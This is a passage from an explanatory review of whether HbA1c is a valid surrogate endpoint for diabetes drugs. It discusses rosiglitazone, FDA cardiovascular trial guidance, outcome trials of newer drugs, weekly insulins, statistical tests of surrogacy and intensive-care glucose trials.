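In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) analyzed individual patient records from 33 of the company's trials. For 26 of the 29 trials they compared, the records showed more heart attacks than the summaries used in earlier analyses. Even so, the odds ratio for heart attack was 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), and it fell to 1.09 when they added trials with only summary data. The odds ratio for heart failure was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09).

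The heart attack risk from rosiglitazone was probably overstated, and the true increase may be small or zero. But the drug does cause heart failure, because drugs of its class make the body retain fluid, which strains a weak heart. In RECORD's interim results, heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone as in the control group. HbA1c could not have revealed either finding, since it fell as expected.

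Pioglitazone activates the same receptor as rosiglitazone and lowers HbA1c by a similar amount. In its outcome trial of 5,238 high-risk patients, heart attacks, strokes and deaths together were 16% less common than on placebo (p = 0.027), although the broader primary endpoint was not significantly reduced (p = 0.095). Nissen and Wolski suggest that the two drugs may differ because pioglitazone has better effects on blood lipids. Rosiglitazone's label reported an 18.6% rise in LDL cholesterol at the higher dose.

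### The FDA's rules of 2008 and 2020

In February 2008 the FDA published draft guidance explaining that it did not require proof of heart benefit before approving a diabetes drug because doing so might delay many useful drugs for a disease that often requires several at once. The draft suggested running long cardiovascular trials after approval instead. Within months, the controversy over rosiglitazone led the agency to change its position. An advisory committee met in July, and in December the agency issued new guidance telling companies to show that a drug did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably.

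The December guidance defined "unacceptably" by limiting the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio. It had to be below 1.8 before approval, and if it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run another trial after approval to show it was below 1.3. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, a company needs about 120 cardiovascular events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 610 to rule out 1.3. Because they needed so many events, the trials that followed enrolled thousands of people who already had heart disease.

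The FDA withdrew this guidance in March 2020 because, according to its Federal Register notice, none of the trials run under it had found an increase in ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), and some had found a reduction. Ischemic events do not include heart failure, for which one of the trials did find harm. The replacement, also a draft, asks for broader safety data, with at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug, including older patients and people with heart or kidney disease. Citeline's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* describes this as favouring longer and broader safety assessment over a targeted heart test.

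The change has drawbacks. In patients who have major cardiovascular events at a rate of 1% a year, 4,000 patient-years would produce about 40 events, far too few to detect a moderate increase. The old rule also led to unexpected discoveries. Companies still have a commercial reason to run large trials, since a proven heart benefit helps sell a drug, but this encourages them to test drugs that look promising rather than those that look risky.

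### What the outcome trials found

Most of these trials added the new drug or a placebo to patients' existing treatment, and doctors in both arms could adjust other glucose drugs. The HbA1c gap between the arms was therefore small, which makes the trials unusually good at showing a drug's other effects. The table shows the HbA1c gap and the results for five drugs tested against placebo and one tested against an active drug. The predicted hazard ratio uses the slope of 18% per HbA1c point from observational studies.

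| Drug (trial) | Compared with | HbA1c gap, in points | MACE hazard ratio predicted from the gap | MACE hazard ratio in the trial | Death from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin (SAVOR-TIMI 53) | Placebo | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| Sitagliptin (TECOS) | Placebo | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.10) | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.14) |
| Empagliflozin (EMPA-REG OUTCOME) | Placebo | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.82) |
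| Liraglutide (LEADER) | Placebo | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) |
| Dulaglutide (REWIND) | Placebo | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.99) | 0.90 (0.80 to 1.01) |
| Tirzepatide (SURPASS-CVOT) | Dulaglutide | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.94) |

For MACE, every prediction lies inside the trial's interval. This is only weak support for HbA1c, because the predicted benefits are so small that even trials of this size can hardly distinguish them from zero or from a benefit twice as large. The predictions disagree with the trial results much more clearly for heart failure and death.

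Saxagliptin and sitagliptin both block DPP-4, an enzyme that breaks down GLP-1, a gut hormone that helps the pancreas release insulin after meals. Their effects on HbA1c and on MACE were nearly identical. But 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.27, 1.07 to 1.51), while the hazard ratio for sitagliptin was 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20). Nobody has found a convincing mechanism, and heart failure was one of many outcomes in the saxagliptin trial, so chance could have played a part. The FDA added a heart failure warning to saxagliptin's label in 2016.

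Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, along with some sodium and water. The trial's investigators set out to show that it was safe, but they found 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths and 35% fewer hospital stays for heart failure. The difference between the groups began to appear within months, far sooner than in UKPDS. A 0.4-point difference in HbA1c can't plausibly explain these results. AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* describes how these unexpected results led companies to run trials in people with heart failure. In the first of these, DAPA-HF, the related drug dapagliflozin cut cardiovascular death and worsening heart failure by about a quarter. More than half of the patients did not have diabetes, and they benefited about as much as those who did. This is the best evidence that a glucose-lowering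 drug can help the heart in a way that has little to do with glucose.

Liraglutide, dulaglutide and semaglutide imitate the hormone GLP-1. They also slow stomach emptying and reduce appetite, so patients lose weight. The newest large result for this class comes from SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets. *Oral Semaglutide Reduces First, Repeat CV Events in SOUL Analysis* (Steinzor, 2026) reports 683 major cardiovascular events, first and repeat, on the drug and 791 on placebo, a 14% reduction.

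SURPASS-CVOT is the most informative trial for judging HbA1c, because it compared two effective drugs that lower it by very different amounts. Tirzepatide acts on the receptors for two gut hormones, GLP-1 and GIP. The trial randomised 13,299 people with type 2 diabetes and artery disease. *Cardiovascular Outcomes with Tirzepatide versus Dulaglutide in Type 2 Diabetes* reports that 801 patients (12.2%) had a MACE on tirzepatide and 862 (13.1%) on dulaglutide. This met the investigators' criterion for showing that tirzepatide was no worse (an upper confidence limit below 1.05 for the hazard ratio), but did not show that it was better.

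HbA1c fell by about 0.8 points more on tirzepatide than on dulaglutide, according to *Optimal Medical Therapy Targeting Metabolic Status for Secondary Prevention*, and patients lost about 6.6 kg more. Blood pressure and triglycerides also improved more. If all these changes mattered as much as observational studies suggest, the hazard ratio should have been well below the 0.88 predicted from HbA1c alone, but it was 0.92. The confidence interval is wide enough to include 0.88, and four years may be too short for the full effect of lower glucose. Alternatively, dulaglutide's benefit to the heart may come mostly from something both drugs do, and the extra glucose lowering may add little.

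Deaths from any cause were 16% lower on tirzepatide, but *GIP in Cardiovascular and Kidney Disease* treats this result as exploratory because the trial did not show superiority on its primary outcome. Steinzor (2026), in *Tirzepatide Linked to Lower Death or HF Event Rates in T2D, HF*, reports that the FDA approved tirzepatide in August 2026 for reducing cardiovascular events in high-risk patients with type 2 diabetes. Lilly began screening patients in May 2020, two months after the FDA withdrew its demand for such trials, according to the American College of Cardiology's *SURPASS-CVOT* (2026), though Lilly must have planned the trial earlier.

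A smaller trial, ACHIEVE-4, compared orforglipron, a GLP-1 tablet, with insulin glargine, a once-daily insulin, in 2,749 people over two years. Gesund.at's *ACHIEVE-4* (2026) reports that HbA1c fell further and low blood sugar was less common with the tablet. Major heart events occurred in 4.2% of people on the tablet and 5.0% of those on insulin, according to Live Well News' *Orforglipron pill was no worse for the heart than insulin* (2026). There were fewer than 140 events in total, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

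### What HbA1c can still get approved

The FDA does not accept HbA1c as evidence about heart outcomes, so companies that want to claim a heart benefit must show it in a trial that measures those outcomes. The agency then adds a separate approved use to the label, as it did for tirzepatide. The FDA's website still listed the 2023 guidance as a draft in February 2026.

The draft warns that a small fall in HbA1c, even a statistically significant one, may not outweigh a serious risk. It also has a sensible rule for companies that want to claim their drug causes fewer episodes of low blood sugar. These episodes are less common when average glucose is higher, so a weak drug or a cautious dose can look safer because it lowers glucose less. The company must therefore show that HbA1c was nearly the same in both arms. The estimated difference must be within 0.1 percentage points, and the upper end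 of its confidence interval within 0.3.

New diabetes drugs are still usually judged by HbA1c. In October 2026, Lilly announced that its experimental drug retatrutide had beaten semaglutide. The headline figures were a fall in HbA1c of 2.2 points, against 1.8 for semaglutide, and more than twice the weight loss (Steinzor, 2026, *Retatrutide Tops Semaglutide on A1C, Weight in Head-to-Head Trial*). It will take a much longer trial to find out whether patients on retatrutide have fewer heart attacks.

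### Weekly insulins

In 2026 the FDA approved two once-weekly insulins for type 2 diabetes. Novo Nordisk's icodec (Awiqli) came first, and Lilly's efsitora (Onswik) followed less than seven months later, on 24 September. Both were supported by evidence of non-inferiority, meaning that any shortfall in HbA1c reduction compared with a daily insulin was within a margin set in advance. Campbell (2026), in *Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa (Onswik) Gains FDA approval for Type 2 Diabetes*, gives the margin for efsitora as 0.4 points, which is looser than the 0.3 the FDA describes as common. The upper limits Campbell gives were all 0.12 or lower, so efsitora would have met either margin.

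The table shows the trials in type 2 diabetes and one trial of each weekly insulin in type 1 diabetes. A negative HbA1c difference favours the weekly insulin.

| Trial | Patients | HbA1c difference, in points | Level 2 or 3 lows per person per year, weekly against daily | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWINT-1 (efsitora) | Type 2, new to insulin | −0.03 | 0.50 against 0.88 | 0.57 (0.39 to 0.84) |
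| QWINT-2 (efsitora) | Type 2, new to insulin | −0.09 | 0.58 against 0.45 | 1.30 (0.94 to 1.78) |
| QWINT-3 (efsitora) | Type 2, on daily insulin | −0.09 | 0.84 against 0.74 | 1.14 (0.83 to 1.56) |
| QWINT-4 (efsitora) | Type 2, also on mealtime insulin | −0.01 | 6.6 against 5.9 | 1.11 (0.85 to 1.44) |
| QWINT-5 (efsitora) | Type 1 | +0.05 | 14.0 against 11.6 | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.41) |
| ONWARDS 6 (icodec) | Type 1 | +0.05 | 19.9 against 10.4 | 1.89 (1.54 to 2.33) |

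The values in the HbA1c column barely vary, but the rate ratios range from about half to almost double. QWINT-1 gave efsitora in a few fixed dose steps, and doctors adjusted the dose a median of twice, compared with eight times for glargine, so its result may reflect the dosing schedule as much as the insulin. In type 1 diabetes, the weekly insulins clearly did worse. In QWINT-5, 10% of patients on efsitora had severe low blood sugar, compared with 3% on the daily insulin.

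The likely reason is that patients can't reduce a weekly dose after injecting it. *Weekly Insulin Efsitora Alfa Gets FDA Approval for Type 2 Diabetes* (Bellini, 2026) gives efsitora's half-life as about 17 days. Someone with type 1 diabetes who falls ill or exercises hard needs less insulin that day, but much of what they injected is still acting. People with type 2 diabetes have some protection because their pancreas usually still makes some insulin and can make less when needed.

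The FDA took account of this. In May 2024 its advisers voted 7 to 4 that icodec's benefits did not outweigh its risks in type 1 diabetes. In July the agency declined to approve it, raising questions about its manufacturing and its use in type 1. Novo Nordisk then reapplied for type 2 only. Efsitora's label advises against using it in type 1 diabetes because of the risk of severe low blood sugar.

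Even in type 2 diabetes, the HbA1c results leave open whether efsitora is as safe as daily insulin. In QWINT-3, 103 of 655 patients on efsitora had a serious adverse event (16%), against 37 of 331 on daily insulin (11%), and most of these events in both groups were cardiovascular. By a simple test, the difference is just short of statistical significance (p is about 0.05), and it didn't recur in QWINT-4, where the rates were 7% and 6%. The difference in QWINT-3 may well be due to chance, but trials of under a thousand people are too small to tell.

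### Sotagliflozin in type 1 diabetes

Sotagliflozin blocks SGLT2 and SGLT1, a related protein that absorbs glucose in the gut. Its maker, Lexicon, tested it as an addition to insulin in type 1 diabetes. In the inTandem3 trial of 1,402 patients, HbA1c fell by 0.46 percentage points more on sotagliflozin than on placebo over 24 weeks. Patients on the drug also lost about 3 kg and had fewer blood-glucose readings of 55 mg/dL or below.

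But 3.0% of patients on sotagliflozin had diabetic ketoacidosis, against 0.6% on placebo, or about one extra case for every 42 people treated for less than six months. The drug makes the kidneys remove glucose without insulin's help, so patients need less insulin, but too little insulin causes ketoacidosis. Glucose can stay close to normal while this happens, so a patient who relies on a high reading as the warning sign may not realise that anything is wrong.

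The trial's primary endpoint included ketoacidosis but did not reflect how serious it was. The endpoint was the share of patients who reached an HbA1c below 7% without severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, which was 28.6% on sotagliflozin and 15.2% on placebo. A patient who ended up in intensive care with ketoacidosis counted as one failure, the same as a patient who finished with an HbA1c of 7.1%.

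FDA advisers split 8 to 8 on the drug in January 2019, and the agency rejected it two months later. Lexicon then sought approval only for people with type 1 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In October 2024 the advisers voted 11 to 3 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks for that group, and the FDA rejected the drug again in December.

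## Does HbA1c pass the statistical tests for a surrogate?

Rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c but caused heart failure, and sotagliflozin lowered it but caused ketoacidosis. A few such drugs aren't enough to show how often HbA1c is misleading. How often that happens matters because companies rely heavily on HbA1c. *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?* (Baechle, Scherler and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of the 26 diabetes trials that led to FDA approval between 2003 and 2012. All 26 used HbA1c as the main measure of benefit, and only seven included a discussion of why. Statisticians can check a surrogate within a single trial or across many trials, and researchers have tried both with HbA1c.

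### Why a good predictor can be a poor surrogate

A risk marker can fail as a surrogate because the treatment also affects survival by other routes, as the drug trials showed. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that this doesn't always make the surrogate invalid. If a drug carries a fixed risk of a fatal side effect, larger improvements in the surrogate can still go with better survival, but a risk that grows in proportion to the improvement can cancel the benefit. Insulin and sulfonylureas probably fit the second case to some extent, because lowering glucose further with them causes more severe hypoglycemia.

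Another reason is that a separate factor, such as depression, can raise both HbA1c and the risk of death, and lowering glucose does not treat that factor.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a test that uses data from one trial. In their usual form, the criteria require that the treatment changes the surrogate, that it changes the clinical endpoint, and that the surrogate predicts the endpoint. The fourth criterion is much harder to meet: among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment they took must make no difference to the endpoint. In symbols,

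P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the clinical endpoint, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment.

HbA1c came close to meeting the fourth criterion in the DCCT, where it accounted for more than 90% of the benefit. It failed for deaths in ACCORD, where adjusting for HbA1c increased the estimated harm instead of removing it.

Both results are less certain than they look. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value differs from an experiment that sets the value, because other factors still affect both the surrogate and the outcome. In ACCORD, for example, patients in the two arms who had the same HbA1c differed in how well they had responded to treatment. A trial also cannot confirm the fourth criterion, because if no significant treatment effect remains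 after adjustment, the surrogate may have captured the whole effect or the trial may have been too small to detect the rest.

### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when better values of a surrogate are associated with better patient outcomes, but a treatment that improves the surrogate makes those outcomes worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that suppressed ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of disordered heartbeat. People with more of these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug won approval because it reduced them. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

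An invented diabetes trial with 1,000 people in each arm shows how this can happen:

| HbA1c during the trial | Standard arm | Treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5% | 500 people, 15 deaths (3%) | 800 people, 40 deaths (5%) |
| 7.5% or above | 500 people, 30 deaths (6%) | 200 people, 16 deaths (8%) |
| Everyone | 45 deaths | 56 deaths |

Suppose that in both arms of a trial, people with lower HbA1c die less often. The treatment moves 300 of the 1,000 people who take it into the lower-HbA1c group, which on its own would prevent nine deaths. But it also kills 20 of the 1,000 in a way unrelated to glucose, so there are 11 more deaths overall. Investigators who measured only HbA1c would report a success. HbA1c would fail Prentice's fourth criterion, because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same HbA1c. But testing that criterion requires death counts, and people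 use a surrogate to avoid waiting for those.

### Comparing effects across trials

Trial-level surrogacy uses completed trials to judge whether HbA1c results could predict the outcomes of the next one. In 1997 the statisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes proposed a way to measure it. Each trial supplies two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the clinical endpoint, and the analyst fits a line through all the trials:

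log relative risk = intercept + slope × difference in HbA1c between the arms

A good surrogate has a slope other than zero, so larger falls in HbA1c bring larger benefits. Its intercept is zero, so a drug that doesn't change HbA1c doesn't change the outcome. The correlation between the effects on HbA1c and on the outcome is close to 1, so the trials lie near the line and a new drug's effect on HbA1c accurately predicts its effect on the outcome. Side effects that all drugs share would shift the intercept, and side effects that differ between drugs would scatter the trials around the line. Chance also scatters them, so even a perfect surrogate can have a weak correlation if the trials are small.

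### Deaths

Baechle and colleagues applied these criteria to deaths from any cause in type 2 diabetes. They started from an earlier review of drug trials lasting at least 24 weeks and extracted 346 pairs of effects from 205 trials. The slope was 0.129 (−0.043 to 0.302), the intercept was 0.022 (−0.125 to 0.170) and the correlation was −0.01.

That slope implies that a one-point fall in HbA1c multiplies the risk of death by e^−0.129, or 0.88. The ends of the interval give 0.74 and 1.04, so the data are consistent with anything from about a quarter fewer deaths to 4% more. Baechle and colleagues conclude that HbA1c is not a valid surrogate for death. Their data don't validate it, but they could hardly have done so. The central estimate also roughly matches the observational studies cited by the ACCORD investigators, which found 12 to 14% more deaths for each one-point rise in HbA1c.

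The main weakness is the small number of deaths. The 205 trials had 361 in total, about one for each pair of effects, while ACCORD alone had 460 in its main results. The median trial lasted 26 weeks, and UKPDS took well over a decade to show a clear fall in deaths. Baechle and colleagues expected this problem and asked investigators from 243 trials for longer follow-up, but only 63 replied, and the team could add follow-up for just 13 trials. They also weighted each pair by the precision of its HbA1c result, because weights based on so few deaths might have been extreme. A trial with no deaths could therefore count as much as a trial with many. With this much noise, the correlation would probably be near zero even if HbA1c were a perfect surrogate.

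They also looked at absolute risk, and argue that the interval there is narrow enough to exclude any useful effect. But only about 0.3% of participants died, so a 12% relative reduction in deaths would be less than 0.04 percentage points. The interval extends to 0.117 points for each point of HbA1c, so it does not exclude an effect of that size. The intercept was close to zero, as Daniels and Hughes require, although Baechle and colleagues count all three criteria as unmet.

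Larger trials show a similar result. Rivera, Rodríguez-Zúñiga and colleagues (2021), in *Glycated hemoglobin as a surrogate for evaluating the effectiveness of drugs*, used 19 placebo-controlled trials, each with at least 1,000 participants and at least a year of treatment or follow-up. The correlation for death was 0.34 (−0.14 to 0.69). The researchers followed IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, in accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval reaches 0.85. This test is very strict, because with 19 trials the correlation itself would have to be about 0.94 to pass.

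*Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for macrovascular and microvascular complications* (Bejan-Angoulvant, Cornu and colleagues, 2015) compared the eight trials of intensive against standard treatment, which included 33,396 patients. It found no significant link between the fall in HbA1c and deaths, heart attacks or strokes. The only significant link was with severe hypoglycemia, in a sensitivity analysis.

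In all three analyses, which cover largely separate trials, the estimated slope for death favours lower HbA1c but is not statistically significant. Lowering HbA1c may well reduce deaths slightly on average. But a drug's effect on HbA1c is not enough to safely infer that it saves lives, and in ACCORD, intensive glucose lowering increased deaths.

### Major cardiovascular events

MACE is easier to study than death because it is more common, and the FDA's 2008 rules led companies to run large trials that counted it. In *Glycosylated Hemoglobin as a Surrogate for the Prevention of Cardiovascular Events*, Ambrosi, Daumas and colleagues (2020) analyzed 14 of these trials, with 128,149 patients, 12,114 of whom had a MACE. The correlation between the reduction in HbA1c and the reduction in MACE was 0.88 (0.67 to 0.96), and they concluded that HbA1c is an appropriate surrogate for cardiovascular events.

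Rivera and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from similar trials, partly because they analysed each outcome separately. Their correlation was 0.81 for stroke but only 0.20 for heart attack and 0.08 for heart failure. Maiorino, Longo and colleagues (2021), in *Improvement of glycemic control and reduction of major cardiovascular events*, found the same pattern in 18 trials. Each extra point of HbA1c reduction went with 26% less MACE and 41% fewer non-fatal strokes. They attribute the whole link with MACE to stroke, which slightly overstates their results. They also estimated about 16% lower risk per point for both heart attack and cardiovascular death, though neither estimate was statistically significant.

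Baechle and colleagues had deliberately left out these trials. Doctors could add other glucose-lowering drugs in both arms, so the difference in HbA1c doesn't measure the trial drug's effect alone. The participants were also unusual. By some estimates, as few as 4% of ordinary patients with type 2 diabetes would have qualified.

A more serious objection is that the trend may come from the mix of drugs. DPP-4 inhibitors lower HbA1c by about 0.3 points in these trials and don't reduce MACE, while GLP-1 drugs usually lower it more and do reduce MACE. A line through these two groups would link larger HbA1c reductions to fewer MACE even if lowering glucose had no effect on them. The slope is also steeper than observational data predict. In those data, each extra point of HbA1c goes with 18% more cardiovascular events, which implies a 15% fall for each point of reduction. The 26% fall per point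 in the trials suggests that the slope partly reflects other effects of the stronger drugs.

Hasebe, Yoshiji and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of antihyperglycemic therapies on cardiovascular and heart failure outcomes*, used a wider mix of 35 trials, including UKPDS, ACCORD and the rosiglitazone trials. MACE fell 14% for each point of HbA1c reduction, close to the observational prediction, but the link between HbA1c and MACE was not significant within each type of treatment. Heart failure risk was instead linked to body weight and was 7% lower for each kilogram lost. SGLT2 inhibitors reduced heart failure by more than either weight or HbA1c could explain.

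Hasebe and colleagues excluded trials whose arms had the same HbA1c, although those trials are the best test of the intercept. One of them, CAROLINA, compared the DPP-4 inhibitor linagliptin with a sulfonylurea and found no significant difference in MACE or heart failure, as a zero intercept would predict.

*Glucose-Lowering and the Risk of Cardiovascular Events With Antidiabetic Therapies* (de Carvalho, Nogueira and colleagues, 2022) combined 126 trials with 270,874 people and found that, overall, a greater fall in HbA1c did not significantly predict less MACE (p = 0.10). There was a link among SGLT2 inhibitors, GLP-1 drugs and pioglitazone, but those are the drugs that reduced MACE against placebo in the same data. Treatment reduced MACE in trials where severe hypoglycemia was rarer on the study drug, but not where it was more common. This fits the idea that hypoglycemia offsets some of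 the benefit of lower glucose, although the two groups of trials also tested different drugs.

The best answer to the objection about mixing drugs comes from *Cardiovascular risk reduction with glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists is proportional to HbA1c* (2025), which covers only GLP-1 drugs. Across ten trials with 73,263 people, each additional percentage point of HbA1c reduction was associated with 27% less MACE (p = 0.015), while weight change was not significantly associated with MACE. But a stronger drug or a higher dose lowers HbA1c more and probably also increases the drug's other effects. The review *GLP-1 receptor agonists beyond glycemic control* treats the result as hypothesis-generating for this kind of reason.

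The table shows the published slopes converted to the same scale. The death estimate for Rivera and colleagues uses the slope that Baechle and colleagues quote, and the death estimate for Bejan-Angoulvant and colleagues is an odds ratio.

| Analysis | Trials | Outcome | Predicted risk ratio for a one-point fall in HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baechle and colleagues | 205, mostly short | Death | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.04) |
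| Rivera and colleagues | 19 | Death | 0.73 (0.45 to 1.16) |
| Bejan-Angoulvant and colleagues | 8 | Death | 0.80 (0.58 to 1.11) |
| Maiorino and colleagues | 18 | Death | 0.82 (p = 0.19) |
| Maiorino and colleagues | 18 | MACE | 0.74 (p = 0.007) |
| Hasebe and colleagues | 35 | MACE | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.96) |
| *Cardiovascular risk reduction with glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists is proportional to HbA1c* | 10, all of GLP-1 drugs | MACE | 0.73 (p = 0.015) |

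SURPASS-CVOT, which compared tirzepatide with dulaglutide, offers a rough check on these slopes because none of the analyses included it. For its HbA1c gap of 0.8 points, the two steep slopes predict a hazard ratio for MACE of about 0.78, and the slope from Hasebe and colleagues predicts 0.89. The observed ratio was 0.92. The shallower slope's prediction was closer, but the steep slopes are uncertain enough that one trial can't rule them out.

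HbA1c is at best a moderate surrogate for MACE and is close to useless as one for heart failure. It is plausible that MACE falls by about 15% for each one-point reduction in HbA1c, averaged across drugs.

### How much of the benefit runs through HbA1c?

Mediation analysis uses individual patients' records to estimate how much of a drug's effect passes through a particular measurement. The analyst first estimates the benefit that would have remained if the drug had left HbA1c at the placebo group's level, which is the direct effect. Then

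share through HbA1c = 1 − (direct effect / total effect)

A share of 100% would correspond to Prentice's fourth criterion, with nothing left for the drug to do by other routes.

In *Temporal and subgroup disparities in mediation effects on cardiovascular outcomes*, Peng, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of two GLP-1 drugs' effects on MACE that HbA1c accounts for. The share was 38% for liraglutide (14 to 194%) and 52% for semaglutide (30 to 87%). Urine protein and blood pressure accounted for less. *Exploring potential mediators of the cardiovascular benefit of dulaglutide* gives 17 to 36% for dulaglutide, depending on the method. A share above 100% has no literal meaning and reflects how uncertain the estimates are.

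Semaglutide's total effect on MACE should be the same whichever measurement the analyst studies, but the estimate was twice as large in the blood pressure analysis as in the urine protein analysis. Peng and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models and in how often the trial took each measurement. The percentages are therefore probably much rougher than they look.

The SELECT trial gives another reason to doubt that these shares measure the effect of glucose. It tested semaglutide in 17,604 people who had cardiovascular disease and were overweight but did not have diabetes, and MACE fell by 20%. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction* (Colhoun, Lincoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated that HbA1c accounted for 29% of the effect, with an interval from −21 to 121%. Everyone started below 6.5%, so there was little high glucose to correct. A fall in HbA1c might instead show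 who took the injections regularly or responded well to them, and Colhoun and colleagues say that mediation analysis can't distinguish a cause of the benefit from a marker of it. The shares also don't add up, since waist circumference alone accounted for 64% but all 12 measurements together accounted for only 31%.

### Eyes, kidneys and nerves

Researchers have tested HbA1c much less at trial level for microvascular complications, even though these are the outcomes for which the FDA accepts it as a surrogate. The kidney results are poor. Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.04 (−0.52 to 0.47) between effects on HbA1c and effects on kidney injury, and the 2025 analysis of GLP-1 drugs found no significant link with kidney outcomes. Some drugs protect the kidneys by means other than lowering blood sugar. In CREDENCE, the SGLT2 inhibitor canagliflozin reduced kidney failure by about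 a third, although HbA1c differed by only 0.25 percentage points between the groups.

HbA1c does better with early damage, for which it is a reasonable surrogate when the treatment works mainly by lowering glucose. In four trials that set out to lower glucose, dividing each trial's effect (on a log scale) by its HbA1c gap gives a reduction per point of HbA1c of 32% for worsening retinopathy in the DCCT, about 27% for microvascular endpoints in UKPDS and for retinopathy in ACCORD, and 17% for microvascular events in ADVANCE. The observational figure was 37%. Four trials with different endpoints are too few for a proper regression, but the effects are all in the same direction and broadly similar in size, despite different patients and drugs. The evidence is weaker for later harm, since kidney failure and eye surgery were equally common in ACCORD's two arms.

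Kidney researchers use protein in the urine as a surrogate. Heerspink, Collier and colleagues (2025) combined individual records from 48 randomised trials with 85,681 participants to test whether a treatment's effect on urine protein at six months predicts its effect on clinical outcomes. There seems to be no comparable analysis of HbA1c and eye disease.

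## Does tight glucose control help patients in intensive care?

Trials in intensive care can show within weeks whether lowering blood glucose reduces deaths. Severe illness often raises blood glucose, even in people without diabetes, because the liver releases more of it and the body responds less to insulin. Patients with higher glucose die more often. HbA1c changes too slowly to guide treatment during a stay of a few days, so the surrogate is blood glucose itself. Nurses measure it every few hours and lower it with insulin given through a vein.

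Researchers also define severe hypoglycemia differently in this setting. A sedated patient can't report symptoms or ask for help, so the trials count any reading at or below about 40 mg/dL. Three trials have shaped the debate:

| | Leuven (2001) | NICE-SUGAR (2009) | TGC-Fast (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,548, in one surgical unit | 6,104, in 42 hospitals | 9,230, in three Belgian hospitals |
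| Glucose target, intensive arm (mg/dL) | 80 to 110 | 81 to 108 | 80 to 110 |
| Glucose at which the standard arm started insulin | Above 215 | Above 180 | Above 215 |
| Morning glucose reached, intensive against standard | 103 against 153 (mean) | 118 against 145 (mean) | 107 against 140 (median) |
| Severe hypoglycemia, intensive against standard | 5.1% against 0.8% | 6.8% against 0.5% | 1.0% against 0.7% |
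| Deaths, intensive against standard | 7.2% against 10.9% (in hospital) | 27.5% against 24.9% (by 90 days) | 10.5% against 10.1% (by 90 days) |

### Leuven

Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues ran the first trial at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and reported it in *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* (2001). All the patients were on mechanical ventilators, and most had just had heart surgery. When doctors gave insulin to patients in the standard arm, they aimed for a blood sugar of 180 to 200 mg/dL.

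In this trial, tight control prevented about one hospital death for every 27 patients. It also reduced bloodstream infections by 46%, kidney failure needing dialysis or similar treatment by 41%, and a nerve disorder common in long intensive-care stays by 44%. According to *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008), the American Diabetes Association and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes guidelines on severe infection, recommended tight control largely because of this one trial.

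The trial had weaknesses that called for more caution. It took place in a single hospital, and staff knew which arm each patient was in. The investigators stopped it early because the interim results looked so good, and stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. Only 98 patients died in intensive care, 35 in the intensive-treatment arm and 63 in the standard arm.

The same group then tried the method on 1,200 much sicker patients in their medical unit. In hospital, 37.3% of the intensive arm and 40.0% of the standard arm died, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.33). Severe hypoglycemia affected 18.7% of the intensive arm, according to *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome*.

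In *Intensive insulin therapy in the medical ICU* (2006), Van den Berghe, Wilmer and colleagues emphasized the 767 patients who stayed at least three days. In that group, fewer patients died with tight control (43.0%, compared with 52.5% without it). But among the 433 who stayed for less time, more died with tight control. Doctors can't tell on admission who will stay three days. The treatment may also affect who does, so the two arms of each subgroup may not be comparable.

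### NICE-SUGAR

*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reported a trial four times the size of the first one. Most of its hospitals were in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Patients qualified if doctors expected them to need at least three days of intensive care, and only about a fifth had diabetes. In the standard arm, nurses reduced and then stopped insulin when glucose fell below 144 mg/dL. Staff in both arms followed a web-based treatment algorithm.

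Average glucose over the treatment period was 115 mg/dL in the intensive arm and 144 in the standard arm. Patients in the intensive arm received about 50 units of insulin a day, three times as much as the standard arm.

By day 90, 829 people had died in the intensive arm and 751 in the standard arm, or about one extra death for every 38 patients treated intensively (odds ratio 1.14, 1.02 to 1.28). The difference in deaths at 28 days was smaller and not statistically significant (22.3% against 20.8%). Bloodstream infections, days on a ventilator, days on dialysis and length of stay were similar in the two arms, so tight control brought none of the other benefits seen in Leuven.

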